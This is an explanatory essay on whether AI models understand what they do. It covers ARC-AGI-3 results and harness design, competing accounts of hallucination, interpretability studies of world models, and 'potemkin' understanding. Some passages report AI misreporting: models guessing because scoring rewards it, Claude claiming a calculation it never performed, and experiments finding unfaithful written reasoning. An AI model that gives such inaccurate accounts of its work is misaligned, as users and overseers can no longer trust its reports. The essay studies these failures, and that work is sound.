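If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An AI that needs fewer actions than the baseline gets a small, capped bonus. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

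At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The scores were this low because the models left most levels unfinished. The squared formula penalizes extra actions heavily, but the foundation stops an AI after about five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would still get about 4%.

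### Three ways to misread a game

In May 2026, ARC Prize tried to find out why. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records from these two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Staff wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it to copy a painted pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated the bucket by the fourth move and had seen another key pour paint by the sixth, but it never connected the two observations.

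Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing those games' rules. A model could also finish a level with a wrong theory of the rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus kept using a version of its wrong theory until it failed.

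Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some right ones, but kept switching between them. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize concluded that a model can beat a level without understanding it. Its analysis fits the skeptics' diagnosis unusually well because it is more specific than a report that the models failed. If understanding a game means having a model of its causes and effects that works on the next level, these two AI models seemed to lack one. However, GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.

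### What the harness threw away

A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model can see, remember and use. ARC Prize deliberately used a minimal one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) pointed out that this harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model at the time, could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

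The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 screens. By its hundredth move, a model would no longer have access to most of its earlier moves.

OpenAI changed two settings to match how it runs its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarized old material when the record became too long. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

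Forgetting may help explain some of the failures that ARC Prize had described. A player that loses its reasoning after each move will naturally keep trying to identify the game, as GPT-5.5 did, and will struggle to apply the lessons of one level to the next. In the mirror game, Opus worked out the mirrored movement at move 4 and discovered at move 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then began following imaginary rules about punching holes. By then, the record would long since have stopped including the first level.

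The harness explains some of the other failures less well. Opus saw both uses of the bucket within six moves, well before the record could have filled up. Its theory about teleporting was wrong from the start, so better memory might only have preserved it.

We can't tell how much of the original diagnosis still holds, because OpenAI did not report a rerun of GPT-5.5 and did not test Opus. The model also mattered, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the secret games with the original harness, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test, but its explanation is specific enough for others to check.

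A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably do badly at these games too, so low scores under those conditions are weak evidence of a lack of understanding. ARC Prize interpreted the replays reasonably, but it could not tell from them whether the model had never formed a theory of the game or had formed one and lost it.

### Is a better harness cheating?

ARC Prize had good reason to keep its harness simple, because engineers can build so much of their own knowledge of the games into a harness that the score measures their work instead of the model's ability. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a harness that Duke University researchers developed using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but left the score at 0% on another.

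This objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no hints about the games and which OpenAI uses for all kinds of work. It applies more strongly to elaborate systems such as Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights.

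That figure is somewhat inflated. When Opus scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran it with Fable 5 and kept the higher score. The public games are also easier than the secret ones, and developers can study them. Still, Schema's instructions are advice on scientific method that would apply to almost any game. The models could evidently follow this advice well, even if they did not adopt the method unprompted.

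### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the secret games in two ways. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarizes long records, much as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

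| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December results) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | not reported |

The December figures come from Faisal. The adapter affected GPT-6 Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, the model scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, while its scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

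This is weak evidence of brittleness because, although the games and the model stay the same, the software change removes the player's memory of its own reasoning, which is a substantial and relevant loss. A fairer criticism is that a capable player should know what to write down. Fable 5.2's lead with the standard harness suggests that models differ in this skill, which matters to people who use AI agents for long projects.

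At its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not win by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Instead, it found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they figure out how a game works.

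The replays also suggest how Astra did it. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which steps remained in its plan. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program each for the maze, combat and the patrols, and a fourth that compared its predictions with what happened. This looks very much like the model of cause and effect that ARC Prize found missing in May. The programs are more direct evidence of such a model than a high score is, though Astra wrote them in a setup that gave it tools the human testers did not have.

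Astra costs much more than human testers. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Chollet's definition doesn't consider computing costs, so this expense doesn't count against Astra. But the definition does consider experience and prior knowledge, which for Astra includes training on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

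### Did the models practice for the games too?

The foundation released the first public games in July 2025, more than a year before it tested GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI could have trained the model on many similar games. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, but if so, Astra had more relevant experience than the human testers, and its efficiency on each secret game is less impressive than it looks.

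Practice would probably help with general habits, such as testing each key once and writing down the result. A model could not learn from practice what a key does in a secret game, because the designers chose those games to have little in common with the public ones. Frieder describes a contest entry whose training we know more about. The system did not train any weights on the test games, and while playing it learned only by keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics processor. One selected version did use weights trained on earlier runs, so general practice may have contributed.

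The winner of the contest for the third version scored 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the contest's $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. Frieder attributes his own result to many design and training choices rather than a single cause. A skeptic can fairly say that much of the intelligence in such a system came from its engineers. That objection is weaker for the provider adapter, which adds memory but no strategy.

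The results therefore contradict the forecast that systems like these would keep failing whenever the rules were new. They are less clear about whether a lack of understanding caused the earlier failures. The failures of early 2026 had at least two causes, a weak memory and weak models. Both improved within months, so ordinary engineering could supply whatever the models lacked.

### From learning rules to inventing ideas

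ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization, but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. Every game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most situations outside a test. The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal says it will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

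This is close to the ability that Gowers found weak in models that do mathematics. It will also be harder to score than a game, whose designers know in advance what counts as winning, because a new idea may be good in a way that nobody planned for.

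## Do models state falsehoods because they do not understand?

ARC-AGI puzzles are hard because their rules are new, but language models can also get ordinary questions wrong. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

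Skeptics say such a model has no notion of a true birthday, while Kalai and his colleagues say it guessed because its training rewarded guessing.

### The skeptics' account

Marcus has collected hallucinations for years. His favorite came from an AI system that falsely claimed he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* he adds a faulty AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer. He thinks the models have no idea who Shearer is, and writes that "they know which words predict which other words".

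Marcus also argues in *Humans versus Machines* that the same process lets language models generalize and makes them hallucinate. A model that can write a new sentence about a person by combining what it has read about similar people can just as easily write a false one. He wants systems that store facts explicitly and keep a model of the world. His example in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* is Alan Turing's 1949 chess program, which updated its model of the board after every move.

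In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow proposed replacing the word "hallucination" with "bullshit", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. A liar tries to hide the truth, while a bullshitter doesn't care what it is. They argue that a chatbot without intentions does not intend to tell the truth, and that any intentions a chatbot does have come from its design, which is meant to produce text that sounds human. They conclude that its output is bullshit even when it is true.

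If true answers are bullshit too, the diagnosis is compatible with any error rate, as is Searle's claim about the Chinese Room. The philosophers did make one claim we can check, that connecting a chatbot to a database or search engine does not work very well. Several studies, some earlier and some later, found that search reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them.

Their argument about design can also be used against them. They compare training to artificial selection, which can give a system a function that nobody wrote into it. But developers also train chatbots to give correct answers, so by the same reasoning, giving correct answers is one of a chatbot's functions. Fisher (2024) takes a middle position in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She argues that language models can bullshit, meaning they can answer factual questions without first assessing whether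 the answer is true, but that with suitable guardrails they need not.

### Facts without a pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, will state falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors.

Their proof compares writing with judging. Suppose a model has to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, where half of them are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can do this, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

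error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

Here *V* is the number of valid responses to a question, *E* is the number of plausible wrong ones, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text. For a birthday, *V* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and *E* is 364. If the training text never gives the date, the model cannot recognize it and will misjudge about half the statements. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − *δ*, or about 99% if *δ* is close to zero.

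Base models seldom misspell words or misname capital cities, because spelling follows patterns and the names of capitals appear constantly in text. But a person's birthday can't be inferred from their name.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a base model will be tested on a birthday that is missing from its training text. They use a method that goes back to Turing, based on the facts that appear exactly once in the text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we had removed one of the 1,000 statements at random before training, there would have been a 20% chance that no mention of that birthday remained. So about 20% of further statements from the same sources should also concern birthdays that are missing from the training text, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

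The facts that appear once are therefore a gauge of how much is missing. The model may remember some of them perfectly well.

### Why guessing pays

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't because of how tests are scored. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for that answer. On such a test, a model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but it earns nothing by saying "I don't know".

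They propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen level of confidence. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline.

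Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how a simple remedy fares under the usual scoring. A model answers each question twice and declines if the answers disagree. This catches many guesses because a made-up answer tends to change between attempts, as with Kalai's birthday. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, the remedy cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%. It also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the more reliable version lower. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the remedy raised the score.

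This shows that a developer who wants a high score has a reason to let models guess, but not that today's models guess for that reason, since the experiment didn't train any model under different scoring. Most of the researchers also worked at OpenAI, which would presumably prefer hallucination to be a fault of the tests "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency", as they put it, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

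### When a name looks familiar

Better scoring would help little if models could not distinguish what they know from what they don't. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, has an internal signal for this distinction. Researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced how they affect one another.

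They found that the features that lead Claude to say it lacks information are active by default for any question. When the question concerns someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress them, so Claude answers. For an unknown name, such as Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and Claude declines.

The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and Claude fairly consistently replied that he plays chess. This can also happen without intervention when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. The familiar name suppresses the default that would have kept Claude from answering, so it produces a plausible answer.

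This is awkward for the claim that models are simply indifferent to truth, because Claude's answer depends on whether it has the relevant knowledge. But the signal responds to the familiarity of a name, which is a much cruder thing than checking whether a claim is true. Anthropic also describes a case that fits the philosophers' account. Asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes said that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one. They themselves called this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. (Their method captures only part of what happens inside the model, so a missing trace is not conclusive.)

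### Does confidence match accuracy?

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, so the probability it gave an answer was close to how often such answers were right. Reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards preferred answers, made the model's calibration worse.

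It is hard to see how a system with no information about truth could do this. Even if the base model only tracks which answers are likely in text, as a skeptic can say, that likelihood was evidently a good indicator of truth on these questions.

Recent models use this information poorly. In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how errors would be scored. All four declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. When the penalty was 3 points per error, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. At that penalty, a score below zero means the model was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions it attempted. All four also scored below zero when the penalty was 9 points, which means each was wrong on more than a tenth of the questions it attempted.

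### Knowing more and guessing less

Reports that hallucination is rising or falling often confuse three quantities. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers incorrectly. The guessing rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct, which also include partial answers and refusals to answer.

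OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer about half the questions. By accuracy alone, the older model is slightly better, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Artificial Analysis runs a harder test, AA-Omniscience, with questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer is not penalized. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in the spring of 2026, at 33, and GPT-6 Astra had the best by the autumn, at 44. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on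 the new version, v1.1, are not comparable with earlier ones.

The other quantities follow from the published figures:

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

The GPT-5.5 row comes from the spring edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the next row from a later edition, and the last two from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in the spring, but when it did not answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in v1.1, but Carbon has the best net score because it declines much more often.

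Progress has not been steady. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a test with questions about people, in which the older o1 made false claims on 16% of the questions, o3 on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. But o3 also got more questions right than o1, since it answered more of them. Google's models showed a similar but smaller rise in 2026. Gemini 4 Argon had a guessing rate of 4%, the lowest in the new version of the test, and its successor Carbon had a rate of 11%. Carbon still has the better net score, and Argon must have got fewer than half the questions right to rank below the leaders with so few errors.

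A low guessing rate is not impressive by itself. In the autumn, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the old version, 1%, but it is a tiny model that could hardly have answered many of the questions correctly.

### What each account predicts

If models make things up because they have no model of the world, better scoring and more training of the same kind should not help much. Hallucination should remain common until developers build in explicit facts or something similar. Kalai's account predicts that errors will mostly involve facts that are rare in the training text, and that a model can make far fewer errors without learning more facts, as long as its training makes declining to answer worthwhile.

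The results fit Kalai's account better. Carbon makes about a fifth as many errors as Fable 5.1 but also gets fewer questions right, so greater knowledge can't explain its low error rate. There is also no sign that it understands law or health more deeply. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show the same contrast. But developers haven't said exactly what they changed, so these comparisons do not show that scoring was the cause.

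Guessing also doesn't explain every falsehood. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a task that doesn't depend on a rare fact missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model of the task, and these are the errors a skeptic could most plausibly blame on a lack of understanding. But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gets the count right by spelling the word out letter by letter, so fixing the error did not require a new kind of AI.

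The skeptics are still right that models make things up, and one invented answer in every twenty hard questions is too many for a doctor or a lawyer who can't tell which one it is. The prediction that models will always make things up may turn out to be literally true, but it is much less interesting if the rate keeps falling.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several proofs seem to support the stronger claim. Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that one version is trivial because most language models give every string of words some probability, so every false statement has some chance of appearing. By that standard, a model that makes one error in a trillion answers hallucinates, so it is more useful to ask how often a model makes errors.

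Their own theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must hallucinate about arbitrary facts at roughly the rate at which such facts are missing from its training text. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes this result from the weaker conclusion that some hallucination must occur, and points out that one form of the bound gives no information once the training text is large enough compared with the number of statements left out of it.

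"Calibrated" here means that a model produces each kind of statement about as often as it appears in its training text. People rarely write "I don't know when she was born", so a model that says this whenever it should is badly calibrated in this sense, even if its confidence in its own answers is exactly right. The theorem covers base models, and developers can avoid its conclusion by training a model to stop imitating text in this respect.

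Kalai and colleagues cite a different line of work that finds a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. A model that only reproduces its training data makes no new errors, but it also misses any valid output that the data doesn't contain. This trade-off gives some support to Marcus's point that generalizing and hallucinating go together.

None of these results depends on whether the system understands anything. The bound on arbitrary facts holds for every method of learning from the same examples, and a brilliant historian who has read the same documents cannot work out a missing birthday either. She would say that she doesn't know. (How often people do invent memories is another matter.)

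Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8. Dennett would have called this competence without comprehension. The system is nearly useless, though. The hard part is building one that can answer as wide a range of questions as a chatbot and still reliably say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

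## Does what happens inside models explain when they generalize and when they fail?

A test score can show that a model failed but usually not why, so some researchers look for the cause inside the model. Here, understanding means having a world model, an internal representation of the rules or structure behind the data. For example, a network trained only on lists of driving directions has a world model if it internally represents the street map. If a lack of understanding causes failures on new cases, as skeptics believe, networks with a good world model should generalize and networks without one should fail.

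### A network that learned to add

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums.

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest, just as a lookup table would. Nanda and colleagues kept training it on the same sums, and after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%.

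They then worked out its method. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The angle for a number *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. To add *a* and *b*, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score of

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. On any single circle, some wrong answers score above 0.998, so the network uses five circles with different values of *k*. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, and an answer that is one too high scores about −2. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five circles from the network's calculations, its performance fell to chance. Deleting all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

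The circle method formed gradually while the network was still failing on unseen sums. For a while the network contained both the method and the memorized answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums jumped only as training removed the memorized answers. That removal depended on weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's weights during training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the circle method as established and tries to explain why training finds it.

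This answers Saba's claim that a trained network is a fuzzy lookup table. Nanda's network began as something like a lookup table and ended with a procedure, without any new data. The result also partly supports the skeptics, because the network generalized only once it had a general method. The method was also narrow. The network treated every number as a separate symbol, so it had no way to relate a number that never appeared in training to the others. Marcus described this limit in 1998.

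### Taxi directions with and without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions contained a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southeast". They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random drives. The first found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

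Vafa and colleagues doubted that either network had learned the map. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, any continuation that works from one should work from the other. On a test of this, where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-drive network scored 0.50. They also drew the map implied by the random-drive network's routes, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

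Next, they replaced some of the networks' moves with random legal turns, much as a closed road might force a detour. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Chance of a forced turn at each move | Shortest-route network | Random-drive network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% valid routes | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 moves. With a 1% chance of a forced turn at each move, about 32% of such routes would include at least one (1 − 0.99³⁸). The network failed on 31% of its routes, so a single forced turn was apparently often enough to make a route fail.

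This seems to fit the skeptics' argument, since the network performed superbly without a coherent map and then failed after a small change. But the random-drive network is hard to explain this way, because its implied map was also incoherent and it still handled most detours.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, explained this by looking inside the networks. They tried to read the taxi's current location from each network's internal activity and tested whether the network represented which streets connect which corners. At each move, their detour test had a 75% chance of replacing the network's choice with the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

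| Training data | Corners identified reliably | Streets recovered | Trips completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random drives, large network | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random drives, smaller network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |

So the random-drive network had an accurate map after all, and it used that map to choose its moves. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the network's internal activity to represent the taxi at a different corner, it usually chose the right move for the new corner.

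The network failed because it sometimes lost track of its location. It represents more than 4,500 corners as overlapping patterns of activity. On long trips far from the destination, the signal for the current corner gets weaker, and the pattern for another corner can overpower it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at the other corner. A driver with a perfect map would make the same mistake if she were wrong about which corner she had reached. Strengthening the correct signal raised the large network's success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

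Vafa and colleagues were therefore right about the shortest-route networks but wrong to infer from bad directions that the random-drive network had a bad map. The table partly supports the skeptics' causal claim, since networks without a map could not handle detours at all. It doesn't prove the claim, because random drives also give a network practice with odd routes, and there were 91 million random drives but only 2.9 million shortest routes. The smaller random-drive network also did better than the large one, though its map was only about as good, so a good map isn't the only thing that matters.

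### Ellipses instead of gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well without knowing why they move that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

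In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it had not seen. Then they trained it further to output the force on each planet. A network that had already learned Newton's law should learn this easily, but its force predictions were poor. They used a program to find the formula that best fit its answers, and got a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which does not include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

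In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never learned this properly, so it could hardly calculate distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the network more stable.

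What their network learned depended on how much of the past it could see. With the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only the last two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly. In effect, they could choose between Kepler and Newton by changing one setting. (They showed that the information was present in the network, which is weaker than showing that the network used it.)

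So it was premature to conclude from the 2025 result that networks of this type can't learn physical laws. But the reply gives the skeptics' critics only limited support, because researchers who already knew the law chose the setting that produced its result.

The comparison also complicates the link between understanding and performance, because the Kepler version made more accurate predictions than the Newton version. A curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to small errors. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newton version would do better on unfamiliar kinds of motion, as a skeptic would expect.

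### Othello and a bag of rules

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or what the board looked like. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they edited this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the board is easier to read if each disc counts as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

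This became a standard counterexample to the claim that training on sequences can only produce surface patterns. Later results were mixed. The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games played almost perfectly when the researchers forced it to make unusual moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. As with the taxis, the better network had more varied data and far more of it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists about 24 million synthetic games and 133,000 championship games.

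In 2025, Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict Othello moves and trained them further to predict the whole board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. They had recovered "enough of" the board to predict next moves, which was all their original training had rewarded.

Language models do arithmetic in a similarly patchy way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including two versions of Llama 3, answer questions like 226 − 68. They found that the models combine many simple patterns rather than using a general method or a table of memorized answers. Individual units in the network respond to these patterns, and each makes certain answers a little more likely. One unit responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180,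 while others respond when the first number is even or when a number falls in some range.

Rules like these can together determine an answer that none could determine alone. Suppose one rule favors answers from 150 to 180, another favors answers ending in 8, and a third favors answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third narrows these to 158, the correct answer.

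To check that the models used these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the units for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Llama had plenty of relevant rules for the problems it got wrong, but they favored the right answer less strongly than on the problems it got right.

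This "bag of heuristics", as they call it, fits neither of Saba's robots. It generalizes to sums the model has never seen, which a lookup table can't do, but it makes errors that a proper method would not. A skeptic could reasonably say that competence without understanding looks like this inside a model. However, the models studied were older, answered in one step, and treated each number up to some limit as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

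### Right definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams designed for people may be poor tests of AI. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake consistently, so a few well-chosen questions will expose it. If models misunderstand things in ways that people never do, they could pass the same exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the false villages that Goodfellow also used to describe image classifiers.

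"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they could define. The models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined, they misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for random guessing, and got about 40% wrong when asked to produce or edit an example. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

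The paper reports the classification figure as 55%, because it doubles the error rate so that guessing counts as 100%. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. That is fair, but the post then halves all three figures, and the paper doubled only the classification figure. The post also objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study didn't measure how often people fail in the same way. This matters a lot, because the paper's argument depends on people not failing this way. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalize badly.

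If understanding is an ability, as Hills suggests, a model that can define a rhyme scheme but not follow it lacks part of that ability. The strongest evidence of such a gap comes from asking models to judge their own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, which is hard to attribute to difficult questions or strict grading. But the reasoning model o3-mini did so only 1.5% of the time, so language models don't inevitably contradict themselves this often. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025.

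### Does the written reasoning matter?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. Reading it is an easier way to look inside the model only if the chain is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Several experiments suggest that many chains are not faithful.

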